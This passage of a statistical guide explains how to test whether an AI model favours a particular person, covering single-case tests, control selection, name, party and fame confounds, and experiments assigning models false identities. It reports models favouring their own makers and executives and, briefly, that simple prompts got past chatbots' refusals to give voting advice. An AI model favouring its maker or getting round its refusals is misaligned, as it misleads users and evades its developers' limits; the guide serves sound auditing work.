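Their mean is 50 and their standard deviation is 6. If she had tested only one of the controls at 50%, the standard error of the difference would have been 2.2 points. The test statistic would be

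$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.50}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000} + \dfrac{0.50 \times 0.50}{1000}}} \approx 5.4,$$

with a p-value of about 5 in 100 million. But the same test between the controls at 61% and 50% gives a $z$ of about 5.0, and nobody has accused the model of favouring the person at 61%.

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they want to know whether one patient's score is unusual and have only a small group of healthy people for comparison. Crawford and Howell published a test for this in 1998, in *Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived from Small Samples*. With $n$ controls whose mean is $\bar{Y}_c$ and standard deviation is $s$, it is

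$$t = \frac{Y_t - \bar{Y}_c}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}},$$

compared with a $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root allows for the ordinary variation of a single person, and the $1/n$ allows for error in the controls' mean. In the example,

$$t = \frac{62 - 50}{6\sqrt{1 + 1/20}} = \frac{12}{6.15} \approx 1.95.$$

With 19 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.07. The lead that looked overwhelming against one control is borderline against 20.

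Using an ordinary one-sample $t$-test is an easy mistake here. It divides by $s/\sqrt{n}$, which gives 8.9 in this example. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains that this test treats the single score as a constant with no variance, whereas Crawford and Howell give it the same variance as the controls' scores. The one-sample test shows only that the target differs from the controls' average, as most of the controls do too.

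*Crawford-Howell (1998) t-test for case-control comparisons*, a guide to running the test in the R programming language, cites Crawford and Garthwaite's finding that alternatives to the test produce more false positives as the number of controls grows. This effect can be calculated for the one-sample test. If the scores follow a bell curve, that test would flag an ordinary name 32% of the time with five controls, 65% with 20 and 84% with 100. Crawford and Howell's test would do so 5% of the time in each case.

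The standard deviation $s$ also picks up other sources of noise. With $P$ prompts and $R$ answers to each, $s^2$ estimates

$$\omega^2 + \frac{\kappa^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2}{PR},$$

where $\omega$ is the spread of the names' true averages, $\kappa$ measures how much a name's standing varies from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma$ is the sampling noise in one answer. The target's own score contains the same noise, so the test allows for it, provided that the target gets as many prompts and answers as each control. In the example, sampling noise contributes only about 2.5 of the 36 squared points, so even unlimited answers would leave a spread of 5.8 points or so if the rest were due to the names.

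The second test ignores the size of the scores and uses only their rank:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls at least as extreme as the target}}{N + 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of controls. The statistician George Barnard proposed this kind of comparison in 1963, for judging a real dataset against simulated ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the same formula as a test of whether one new case belongs with a reference set. If the target is an ordinary name, it is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking, apart from ties.

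No control reaches 62%, so the one-sided p-value is $1/21$, or 0.048. If the officer would also have reported an unusually low score, she has to double it to 0.095. If the highest control had scored 62% instead of 61%, the one-sided p-value would have been $2/21$, or 0.095.

The added 1 keeps the p-value above zero, as in the permutation test for free text. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published genetics research often omitted it, understating the p-value by about one divided by the number of random rearrangements. This hardly matters with thousands of rearrangements, but with 20 controls it reduces a borderline p-value of 1/21 (about 0.048) to zero.

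The next table shows how much the number of controls matters if their mean stays at 50% and their standard deviation at 6 points.

| Controls | Target's score needed for two-sided p = 0.05 (Crawford and Howell) | Smallest possible one-sided p (rank test) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.2% | 0.167 |
| 10 | 64.2% | 0.091 |
| 20 | 62.9% | 0.048 |
| 50 | 62.2% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 62.0% | 0.010 |

A one-sided rank test needs at least 19 controls to reach the 0.05 level, and with 19 the target must beat all of them to get a p-value of 1/20. A two-sided test needs 39. The Crawford and Howell test works with fewer controls, but it assumes that their scores are normally distributed, and a handful of scores is too few to check this. The rank test doesn't need that assumption, but it doesn't measure how far ahead the target is. A target at 95% would get the same p-value, 0.048, as one at 62%, while $t$ would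 rise from 1.95 to 7.3. The officer should decide in advance which test is primary and whether it is one-sided, then report both tests.

Both tests also depend on which controls she drew. Bates and colleagues point out that such p-values are valid only on average over reference sets, and that an "unlucky" set can produce too many false positives every time it is used. With 20 controls, a rule that flags anyone who outscores them all has an average false-positive rate of 4.8%. But in about one set in eight, the controls all score low enough to push the rate above 10%. This becomes a serious problem when an investigator tests many targets against the same controls.

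In the example, the model chose the target 12 points more often than the average control. With so many answers, that figure is precise to about 3 points either way on these prompts, so the lead is real, and it may well matter to people who lose out because of it. It is much less certain that the lead is unusual, because the control at 61% leads the other 19 by almost as much.

### Choosing the controls

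The officer could get a different answer by choosing different controls. If the controls were too alike, and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 6, the same 12-point lead would give a $t$ of 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.001. If they were unrelated people whose scores had a standard deviation of 12, $t$ would be 0.98 and the p-value 0.34. Twenty variations on "Helen" are therefore a poor set of controls, because their scores will probably be close together and they provide less information than 20 unrelated names.

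The average of a control set can also be the wrong baseline. In Elbouanani and colleagues' test of invented names, women averaged +0.03 and men −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. A Western woman compared with mostly Russian men could look favoured for those reasons alone. The controls have to share the target's group, and if the claim is about the person rather than the name or the fame, they also have to match the target on name and fame.

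Using a few names to represent a whole group is also risky. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Tonneau and colleagues tested 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

There is no standard way to choose a control set. A sensible method is to describe a population, such as "women who applied to this foundation in the past five years", and draw names from it at random. Where the outcome may depend on a real person's reputation, a list of everyone who has held a comparable post would be better. The officer should fix the list before she sees any scores and publish it with the results.

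An investigator should also check whether the result depends on any single name. *AgentFairBench* (2026) publishes all 30 names it uses, five for each combination of race and gender, and reports how its findings change when it leaves out one name at a time. In the worked example, dropping one of the controls at 50% gives a p-value of 0.07, and dropping the one at 61% gives 0.04. Someone who removed the 61% control for some plausible reason after seeing the scores could turn a borderline result into a significant one.

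Invented names and real ones are controls for different claims. In Elbouanani and colleagues' results, Jacinda Ardern scored +0.12, more than three times the highest score among the 1,319 invented names, while Marine Le Pen scored −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23, far below the lowest. So the models' labels depended on who these people are, although the sentence alone should determine the answer in this task. But Ardern's score doesn't show that the models particularly favour her, because John F. Kennedy scored +0.13 and the Italian judge Giovanni Falcone +0.14. A claim that a model favours her over her peers needs a comparison with the spread among real politicians.

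Invented names need checking as well. János Sárközi, one of the two lowest-scoring names, has a surname similar to that of former French president Nicolas Sarkozy, and several of the lowest-scoring names include "Vladimir". Elbouanani and colleagues suggest making sure that neither part of an invented name is politically charged. A web search will also show whether the name belongs to a real person.

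### Absent, invented and generic labels

A small experiment on AI code reviewers shows how different kinds of control can work together. Its labels name AI models, not people, so it offers a design to copy but no evidence about favouring individuals. The experimenter gave three open models the same pieces of code and changed only a line stating which AI model had submitted them. Each reviewer then had to choose between accepting the code and testing it first. Testing took three minutes, and accepting a bug meant losing two hours. The experimenter read the probability of accepting directly from the reviewer's next-token probabilities, which avoided sampling noise.

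The labels included the names of real models, three invented names, and the generic "an external assistant". Another condition had no label. The table gives the changes in probability for one of the reviewers, Qwen3.6-27B. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Language of the instructions | Invented name, compared with no label | Claude Opus 4.6, compared with no label | Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an invented name |
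|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.077 | +0.189 | +0.112 |
| Polish | −0.021 | +0.031 | +0.052 |
| Chinese | −0.031 | +0.080 | +0.111 |

Using only the unlabelled version as a baseline would have overstated Claude's advantage in English and understated it in the other two languages. In English, about 40% of the apparent advantage came from having any name at all, while in the other two languages an unknown name slightly lowered the probability.

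The generic label would have been a worse baseline for another reviewer, gpt-oss-120b. It accepted code less often with any label, and least often with "an external assistant" (−0.20). Compared with that label alone, almost every named model would have looked favoured. "The applicant" might have a similar effect in the officer's prompts, so it shouldn't be her only control.

The experimenter also asked each reviewer afterwards who had submitted the code, and 99.8% of the answers were correct. This shows that the reviewers had read the label, but not that they knew anything about the model it named. Qwen was trained before Claude Opus 4.6 existed, so Qwen was presumably reacting to the word "Claude" or to the look of the label. A model could likewise react to a person's surname without knowing who the person is.

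Three invented names are too few to estimate the between-name spread well. A rank test against three controls can't give a p-value below 0.25. The published intervals come from resampling the 63 pieces of code, not the labels, so they reflect variation between pieces of code but not between invented names. The experimenter checked only ten of the 63 pieces and had an AI model screen the others. A test for favouritism toward a person could use the same kinds of label, but with at least 20 invented names and as many real peers.

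### People with few peers

Some targets have few peers. If only eight people are remotely comparable to a very famous entrepreneur, the smallest possible p-value from a rank test is 1/9, or 0.11. If the peers' scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the Crawford and Howell test would require a lead of about 15 points over their mean for a significant result, and it would assume a normal distribution that nobody could check. It is more honest to report all nine scores and state that the target's was the highest than to add less comparable people until the result is significant.

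The investigator can also use several control groups, such as heads of large companies, leading politicians and well-known entertainers. No group matches the target perfectly, but each differs from the target in a different way, so if the target stands out from all of them, the result doesn't depend on one debatable choice. The investigator should choose the groups beforehand and report every comparison.

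Other models can serve as controls too. Suppose a target leads the same set of people by 12 points in the model under test and by an average of 9 points in ten other companies' models, with a standard deviation of 2 points between models. The single-case formula then gives

$$t = \frac{12 - 9}{2\sqrt{1 + 1/10}} \approx 1.43,$$

with a two-sided p-value of about 0.19. Most of the lead exists elsewhere, perhaps because all the models learned from similar text about the target. This comparison largely removes the effect of fame, because the person is equally famous in every test. It would miss favour that all the models share, and related models count for less than independent ones. So it tests whether one model is unusually favourable to the target, which is often the real accusation against a particular company.

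Another approach is to keep the person and the model the same and vary the supposed reason for the favour. Lehr and colleagues did this by telling GPT-4o that it was a different company's model. Sam Altman's lead over Dario Amodei shrank but didn't disappear. In a related test with company names, they gave models the identity of "Kingo", a fictional model trained by a fictional company, Ramp AI. The models then strongly preferred Ramp AI, which no reputation or training text about the company could explain. The design needs no peers for comparison, but it tests only one reason for favouring someone, so it would find no effect in a model that praised an executive just as warmly under every assigned identity.

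## Separating the person from the name, the group and fame

Even when a model favours the target over 20 controls, the cause may be the spelling of the target's name, their party or gender, or their fame. Each explanation predicts a different result when the investigator changes one of these factors and keeps the others fixed, and the name is the easiest to change.

### What a name does by itself

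A common first name could be enough to make language models from 2018 and 2019 refer to a famous person. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) reports that the largest version of GPT-2, given only the word "Donald", assigned a probability of 70.8% to "Trump" as the next word. The probability was 99.0% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald" and 34.1% even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald".

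They also had eight models write 50 continuations of "[Name] is a" for each of more than a hundred first names, and scored the tone with a sentiment program. In the largest GPT-2, the average negativity score for a name was 0.331, with a standard deviation of 0.077. Donald scored 0.546, almost three standard deviations above the average. This may not be because of the president, since Alice scored 0.620 and no Alice was anywhere near as prominent in the news.

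Those models are old, and even among them the effect varied a lot with training. Given only a first name, GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, produced the right surname for half the newsmakers on the researchers' list, while its predecessor, trained on fiction, did so for none. When the researchers swapped two people's names in short reading exercises, one model changed its answer 9.8% of the time on average, and 34.6% of the time when one of the names was Hillary. The same model trained on a different set of exercises changed its answer only 2.5% of the time.

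*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, from September 2026, studies how names are written, without involving famous people who have them. It tests 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register on 12 tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Only 4,052 of the names were a single token in all 12, and 23,095 were a single token in at least one. For example, a tokenizer might keep "Emily" whole and split "Emilee" in two.

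To test whether this matters inside a model, the researchers built 200 pairs of names. In three small models, one name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three tokens. The names in each pair were matched on length, frequency, and associations with race and gender. The researchers used half the pairs to set up the measurement, which they call NameTrace, and the other half to test it. They put each name into a prompt about, for example, a fellowship, and read the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" from a middle layer of the network, before the model had produced any answer. Each adjective had a weight between −5 and +5, according to how favourable it was.

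Single-token names scored higher by 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring and 0.051 for lending. They also scored 0.059 higher on a medical prompt, where a high score meant more concern about the patient. Without the weights, these gaps are shifts of two or three percentage points in probability. Most of the effect came from one model, Qwen3-4B, whose gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366. Llama's ranged from 0.002 to 0.026.

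The researchers don't claim that the number of tokens causes the difference. They could match names by their frequency in Florida but not by their frequency in the training text, which only the developers can see. A name that appears more often in the training text is more likely to be a single token and may also have better associations.

The NameTrace result need not contradict the finding by Bhetwal and colleagues that token length made little difference to their models' final choices. NameTrace looks at an intermediate stage, and the difference it finds there doesn't always reach the output. At the last layer, the fellowship gap had shrunk, and the gaps for hiring and medical concern had changed sign. Bhetwal and colleagues also judged the effect of token length from a plot of unmatched names and left it out of their regression. Their names were all popular and probably differed little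 in length, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

NameTrace showed that a model can act on a difference between its internal representations of two names. Pushing the representations apart along the measured direction, then reversing the push, shifted a later choice between two options by 9 to 16 percentage points. But the researchers chose the size of the push, so this result doesn't show how much the natural gap matters. Only a difference in the model's answers can support a claim of favour. Where the tokenizer is public, the officer can count the tokens in the target's name and include some control names with the same number.

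Models also have favourite names that belong to nobody in particular. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde collected 44,782 stories by 20 models, with 88,919 named characters, and found that a few names, such as Elara and Elias, kept recurring. Without countermeasures, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model drew every name at random from a list of 14.

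A model could therefore seem to favour a real person called Elias if the test measures how often a name comes up unprompted. Comparing how often the full name comes up with how often the first name appears in fiction would help to expose this. Public records are a better source of control names than the model itself. If the officer asks the model to invent 20, she will probably get its favourites, and forbidding those won't help much. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that new favourites replaced the banned names, while the share of names found in civil registers fell by more than half.

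### Four tests of identity

Suppose the target is Ruth Calder, a famous physicist invented for this example. The officer attributes the same new project proposal to Calder and to 20 controls, and the model chooses Calder's version 12 percentage points more often than it chooses the controls' versions on average. No established procedure identifies what the lead depends on, but four variations on the name swap cover most of the possibilities. The officer can describe Calder without naming her ("the physicist who has directed the Northgate Laboratory since 2015"). She can give the name to someone else ("Ruth Calder, a 24-year-old chemistry student in Leeds"). She can use an alias, a misspelling such as "Ruth Caldar", or another script. Or she can keep the first name and change the surname, to "Ruth Pemberton". The table shows what should happen to the lead under each explanation.

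| Test | Name surface | Group | Fame | The person herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description without the name | Disappears | Stays if the description reveals the group | Stays if the model recognises her | Stays if the model recognises her |
| Namesake with a different identity | Stays | Stays if the namesake is in the same group | Disappears | Disappears |
| Alias, misspelling or other script | Changes or disappears | Stays if the new form suggests the same group | Stays if the model recognises her | Stays if the model recognises her |
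| Same first name, other surname | Stays if the first name is the cause | Stays | Disappears | Disappears |

The last two columns are identical, so these tests can't distinguish favour for Calder from favour for anyone as famous as she is. Separating the two requires a comparison with equally famous people, or an experiment that changes something other than fame.

Every variation needs controls of its own. A misspelt name may make any application look careless, so the officer has to misspell the controls' names as well. The change in the lead is then

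$$D = \left(Y_{t}^{\text{name}} - \bar{Y}_{c}^{\text{name}}\right) - \left(Y_{t}^{\text{variant}} - \bar{Y}_{c}^{\text{variant}}\right),$$

where $Y_t$ is the target's score and $\bar{Y}_c$ the controls' average. If $D$ is close to the original 12 points, the variation has removed the lead. If it is near zero, the lead has survived.

Suppose Calder leads by 10 points when her name is misspelled, while her namesake leads by 2 and Ruth Pemberton by 1. All three results suggest the lead depends on the person or her fame. But when the officer describes Calder without naming her, she leads by only 3 points, which seems to suggest the lead depends on her name.

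The likely reason is that the model often can't identify the person described. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to infer "B is A". GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, but given her name, it usually failed to name her son. Similarly, a model may have learned that Ruth Calder directs the Northgate Laboratory and still fail to identify her from the description "the director of the Northgate Laboratory".

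The officer can check whether the model recognises Calder by giving it the same description in a separate conversation and asking who it is. The conversation has to be separate because asking during the test itself could prompt the model to think of her. If the model recognises Calder in a fraction $r$ of runs, and favours her only when it does, the expected lead is $r$ times the full lead. With $r = 0.25$, a full lead of 12 points would show up as 3, which is what the officer found. Dividing by $r$ recovers the 12 but also multiplies the margin of error by four, so 3 points give or take 2 becomes 12 give or take 8. A description from which the model recognises Calder nearly every time is much more useful.

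Descriptions can also add praise, and a phrase like "the pioneering physicist who transformed her field" will help anyone. It is safer to give every description the same plain pattern of post, place and dates, and to have people who don't know the purpose of the test rate how impressive each one sounds. Even a plain description can include a real achievement, such as directing a large laboratory, so the controls' descriptions should include posts of similar standing.

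Replacing the name with a meaningless string isn't a neutral alternative. In *Fame Bias*, Ji and Rzepka (2024) replaced names with random letters such as "vipkp qixby", and the answers of the older models they tested still changed.

The namesake test fails if the model still associates the name with the famous person. Context strongly affected even GPT-2's predictions. After "Marco", it gave "Rubio" a probability of 98.1% in a sentence about a CNN report and "Polo" 68.4% in one about a new biography. But after "Donald", it still gave "Trump" a probability of a third in a sentence about somebody's best friend. Current models should be much better at using context to tell namesakes apart, and asking them separately who the applicant is will show whether they are.

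The namesake's details should rule out the famous person without mentioning her. "Not the physicist" would still mention the physicist, and the denial itself can affect the model's response. When Lehr and colleagues told models "You are not ChatGPT", the models' preference for the rival model often became stronger.

Aliases have the opposite weakness, because the model may not recognise the person from an obscure one. The officer therefore needs the recognition check here too. A maiden name may suggest another ethnicity, and writing the name in another script may suggest another nationality or lead the model to answer in a different language. A misspelling is the smallest change, and it often alters the tokens while leaving the person recognisable.

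The fourth test can show that one person's reputation has spread to everyone with the same first name, as may have happened to the invented Vladimirs in the study by Elbouanani and colleagues. If Ruth Pemberton had kept half of Calder's lead, that half would count as a name-surface effect, even if Calder's fame had caused it, because every other Ruth would get it too.

### When a candidate stands for a party

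A preference for a candidate can be just a preference for the candidate's party. Before the 2026 US midterms, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%.

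A screenshot of Grok recommending one particular Republican is almost no evidence that it favours her personally, because a model with only a party preference would recommend her 92% of the time. Even if Grok always recommended her, the recommendation would be only $1/0.92$, or 1.09, times as probable as it is from the party preference alone. If GPT had recommended her, the same ratio could be as high as $1/0.03$, or about 33, and it would be reasonable to ask what was special about her.

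A relevant fact about the candidates might still explain the preference. Parikh said that Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment.

The two models named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, which sounds like a separate and striking result. It is close to what the party preferences alone would produce. If each model chose a party at its own rate, independently of the other, they would agree in

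$$0.92 \times 0.03 + 0.08 \times 0.97 \approx 0.105$$

of races, or about 10%. The overlap therefore provides little further information about individual candidates.

An investigator who suspects that a model favours one candidate should compare that candidate with others from the same party in similar races. Primaries are better still, because everyone on the ballot belongs to the same party. Invented candidates allow a cleaner test of the party effect, because the investigator can change only the party label and keep the biography the same.

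The party preference may come from web search results rather than the model. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 races with web search switched off. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT then chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three races. Parikh suggested that GPT's preference is in the model's parameters, while Grok's depends largely on what it searches for and which sources it finds. With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers.

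That explanation is plausible, but Grok refused 27 times out of 30. If it had been made to choose in those races, its Republican share could have been anywhere from 0% to 90%. Each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Those tokens might have had no effect, but a single added line changed GPT-4o's preferences in the study by Lehr and colleagues.

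OpenAI objected that most people use the app rather than the programming interface, and the consumer versions of both chatbots did decline to answer the direct question. Parikh replied that simple prompts got around these refusals and produced largely the same recommendations.

Evidence from ordinary accounts suggests that ChatGPT seldom gave voting advice. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), 167 people in five states asked ChatGPT election questions about a week after the vote. When they named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT identified a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election. In most of the 34, the match was a Democrat. Because the question included a priority, some of these answers may reflect only the candidates' positions.

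Who is asking can also affect the answer. With ChatGPT's memory switched on, answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.08 standard deviations, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). So a candidate could appear favoured in one user's account but not in another's.

Chatbots also show party preferences outside American politics. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study in which all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

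### Matching on group and fame

Fame can change a model's answers even when the task is unrelated to the famous person. Ji and Rzepka replaced the names in short stories and logic exercises with those of celebrities, such as Taylor Swift, or of ordinary people, such as Thomas Barker. In most cases, both kinds of name made the GPT and Gemini models of the time less accurate, and celebrity names lowered accuracy more. The study measured accuracy rather than favour, but it shows that a celebrity's name is not just a label. This can also affect people who share a celebrity's name. Ji and Rzepka note that nearly 4,000 people in the United States are called Michael Jordan.

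The simplest way to allow for group and fame is matching, which means choosing controls who resemble the target on both. Matching needs few assumptions, but it can quickly leave too few controls. Suppose the target is a woman and there are 400 politicians to choose from. If half belong to her party, a quarter of those are women, and a fifth of those women are about as famous as she is, ten remain, which is too few for a rank test to reach the 0.05 level.

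Some people have no equally famous person to be compared with. In the US media counts that Shwartz and colleagues used, Donald Trump had about 2.8 million mentions. Among the people they examined closely, Hillary Clinton came next with 374,000, and Bernie Sanders had 97,000.

Regression makes use of less similar people by estimating how scores change with fame. The investigator fits a model to the controls alone:

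$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} F_i + \gamma G_i + u_i.$$

Here $F_i$ is the number of times that text mentions person $i$, $G_i$ is 1 if the person belongs to the target's group and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is whatever fame and group don't explain. The fitted model gives a predicted score $\hat{Y}_t$ for someone with the target's fame and group. The question is then whether the real score is surprisingly far from the prediction:

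$$t = \frac{Y_t - \hat{Y}_t}{s\sqrt{1+h_t}}.$$

The standard deviation $s$ describes how far individual controls fall from their predictions, and $h_t$ grows as the target becomes less like them. Without any adjustment for fame or group, $h_t$ is $1/n$, and the formula is Crawford and Howell's test. If fame is the only adjustment and $x$ stands for $\log_{10} F$,

$$h_t = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_t - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

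Suppose 20 controls, all from the target's group, have typical counts of about 32,000 mentions ($\bar{x} = 4.5$), with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in mentions goes with 4 more points, and $s$ is 5 points. If the target has about 32,000 mentions and leads the controls' average by 12 points, $t$ is 2.3, which is significant at the 5% level. If the target has the same lead but 2.8 million mentions, we would expect 7.8 points of it from fame alone. That leaves 4.2 points to explain, and $t$ falls to 0.6.

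That second result depends on the relationship between fame and score staying the same far beyond the most famous control, and no data can confirm this. The lead might level off once the model has learned a lot about a person, in which case the regression has wrongly attributed real favour to fame. It might instead grow faster, in which case even the 4.2 points are due to fame.

The count of mentions also only approximates how much the model has read about each person, and errors in the count make the estimated slope too shallow. If 70% of the variation in the controls' counts reflects real differences in exposure and the rest is noise, the true slope is $4/0.7$, or 5.7 points per tenfold increase. For a target whose own count is accurate, the steeper slope would explain another 3.3 of the remaining 4.2 points. A second measure of fame, such as how many basic questions about each person the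 model answers correctly, would show whether the result depends on using mention counts.

Fame includes both how much is written about a person and how friendly or hostile that text is. Adjusting for tone is reasonable if the claim is that the model's output is more favourable to the target than its sources are. If the claim is only that the model treats the target better than her peers, the adjustment removes part of what the investigator wanted to measure. It seems best to report the result with and without the adjustment.

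The investigator's choice of which text to count also matters. If a developer had added thousands of flattering documents about the target to the training data, adjusting for counts from all the training data could hide their effect, whereas adjusting for counts from public sources would leave it visible.

Neither method helps if the target is the only member of a group. A model might favour the only independent candidate because of who she is or because she is an independent, and with no other independents to compare her with, the data fit both explanations equally well.

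### Changing the model's identity

Changing the identity that a model is given avoids some of these problems, because the fame of the person being judged doesn't change. Lehr and colleagues ran 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries to eight models. They discovered the method by accident, when GPT-4o favoured itself on its public website but not when they queried it through the programming interface. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had also favoured themselves on their websites, on 87% to 97% of the words.

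The website's system prompt apparently begins by stating that the model is ChatGPT, but API requests had no such line. Without it, GPT-4o didn't seem able to identify itself. When the researchers asked "Which version of Claude are you?", both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that they were Claude 2.0.

They therefore supplied the identity themselves. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini on 94% of the words and over Claude on 91% when told that it was ChatGPT, but on less than 1% in both cases when told that it was the rival. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less. The false identity reduced its preference for itself over GPT from 99% to 56%, and over Claude from 90% to 12%. Models from four more families, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, also favoured themselves under their true identity, and the false one weakened or reversed the preference.

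Mentioning the name alone didn't explain the preference for GPT, because "You are not ChatGPT" didn't have the same effect. To test whether the models were role-playing, the researchers also told them to be neutral and unbiased, which hardly changed the results. This makes role-play less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model could follow the instruction badly and still be playing ChatGPT.

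The assigned identity also affected ratings. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised different models, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on different models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the option connected with the assigned identity was rated significantly higher. Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

The comparison of companies with their chief executives is the most useful part for claims about individuals. The figures are the average share of words that a model matched in favour of the first name in each pair.

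| Model and pair | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 90.7% | 7.9% | 82.8 |
| Gemini: Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% | 41.2 |
| Gemini: Google over Anthropic | 74.0% | 13.3% | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38.0% | 9.0% | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 80.2% | 66.5% | 13.7 |
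| Gemini: Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% | 1.4 |
| Gemini: Pichai over Amodei | 97.3% | 95.9% | 1.4 |

The preference among companies followed the identity the model was given. Identity had a much smaller effect on the preference among chief executives, and in the last row the effect wasn't statistically significant. Gemini's preference for Pichai, the head of Google, was so strong under both identities that there was little room for it to grow.

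Lehr and colleagues attribute the executives' baseline ratings to fame, but three people are too few to establish this. For example, text about Pichai may be friendlier than text about Altman. The experiment is much stronger evidence about the effect of identity, because the researchers controlled identity themselves.

An investigator who asked GPT-4o about Altman through the programming interface, with no identity line, might have missed whatever part of his advantage depends on the model's being told that it is ChatGPT. The table also doesn't measure the preference on the website, and could overstate it, because the researchers tested the executives only through the programming interface.

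### Favour towards "the head of my maker"

GPT-4o's preference for Altman over Amodei was 13.7 points stronger when the model was told it was ChatGPT. Whether those points count as favour for Altman is debatable. They depend on his running the company that made the model, which identifies him among living people as precisely as his name does. But if the board replaced him, the favour might pass to his successor. The shift that So and Imas measured also depended on the recipient's role.

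The officer can test this by changing who the prompt says runs the model's developer, and measuring each person's lead over the controls.

| Person described | Lead over the controls |
|---|---|
| The target, as current head | 12 points |
| The target, as former head | 5 points |
| An invented successor, as current head | 7 points |

Here the post accounts for 7 points and the target for 5, which happen to add up to the original 12. If they didn't, the target and the post would have some combined effect, and the split would be less clear. The target's 5 points could still be due to fame or group. Some of them may also be due to the post, because a sentence in a prompt may not override the association between the target and the company built up over years of text.

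Favour counts as person-specific selectivity here only if it stays with the person when the relation changes. Favour that does not is more accurately described as "the model favours the head of its maker" than as "the model favours Altman". The two descriptions also lead to different predictions about what will happen when the head leaves.

The distinction between favouring a person and favouring their office makes no difference to somebody who loses a grant to the head's project, and an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty should be just as worried by either. The distinction is also harder to draw for a founder, because nobody else can become the person who founded the company. The officer can't swap in another founder, but she can still tell the model that a different company made it, as Lehr and colleagues did.

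## Searching through many people

Matching on name, group and fame starts with a person whom the model is already suspected of favouring. An investigator who has no one in mind can run the same comparison on everyone in a directory of politicians or executives and see who ranks highest, but someone will rank highest even if the model favours no one.

Suppose the officer tests 1,000 people. She pairs each of them with a closely matched control and has the model choose between the two 100 times, with each listed first in half of the trials. Suppose also that the model favours nobody, so each person has an even chance of winning each comparison. Their shares of wins will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

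A test at the 5% level will flag about 50 of the 1,000 people as differing from chance, about 25 of them for winning too often. (The count depends a little on the test because wins are whole numbers. An exact test starts at 61 wins and flags about 35 people, while the usual approximation starts at 60 and flags about 57.) The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top person will win about 66% of the time. Taken alone, 66 wins out of 100 has a two-sided p-value of 0.002, so an article about only this person would look convincing without misreporting any numbers.

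The example is also generous to the investigator. It leaves out the ordinary spread between names, which would push the top score higher still.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 people, a p-value has to be at or below 0.05/1000, or 0.00005. This keeps the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive in the whole search, at or below 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances (1,000 × 0.00005). A person needs at least 71 wins out of 100 to pass on an exact two-sided test, so the top scorer's 66% is not enough.

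This protection makes real favouritism harder to detect. Someone whom the model really chooses 60% of the time would reach 71 wins in only about 1.5% of searches. To give that person an 80% chance of passing, the officer would need 596 answers per person, compared with 194 for a single test.

Holm's procedure controls the same error and is never stricter than Bonferroni's:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
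2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/1000, the next with 0.05/999, the next with 0.05/998, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is above its threshold, and flag everyone before it.

The gain is tiny with 1,000 people, because the divisor hardly changes near the top of the list, but it can matter with five, where the last threshold is 0.05 instead of 0.01.

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the people flagged. This share counts as zero when the search flags nobody.

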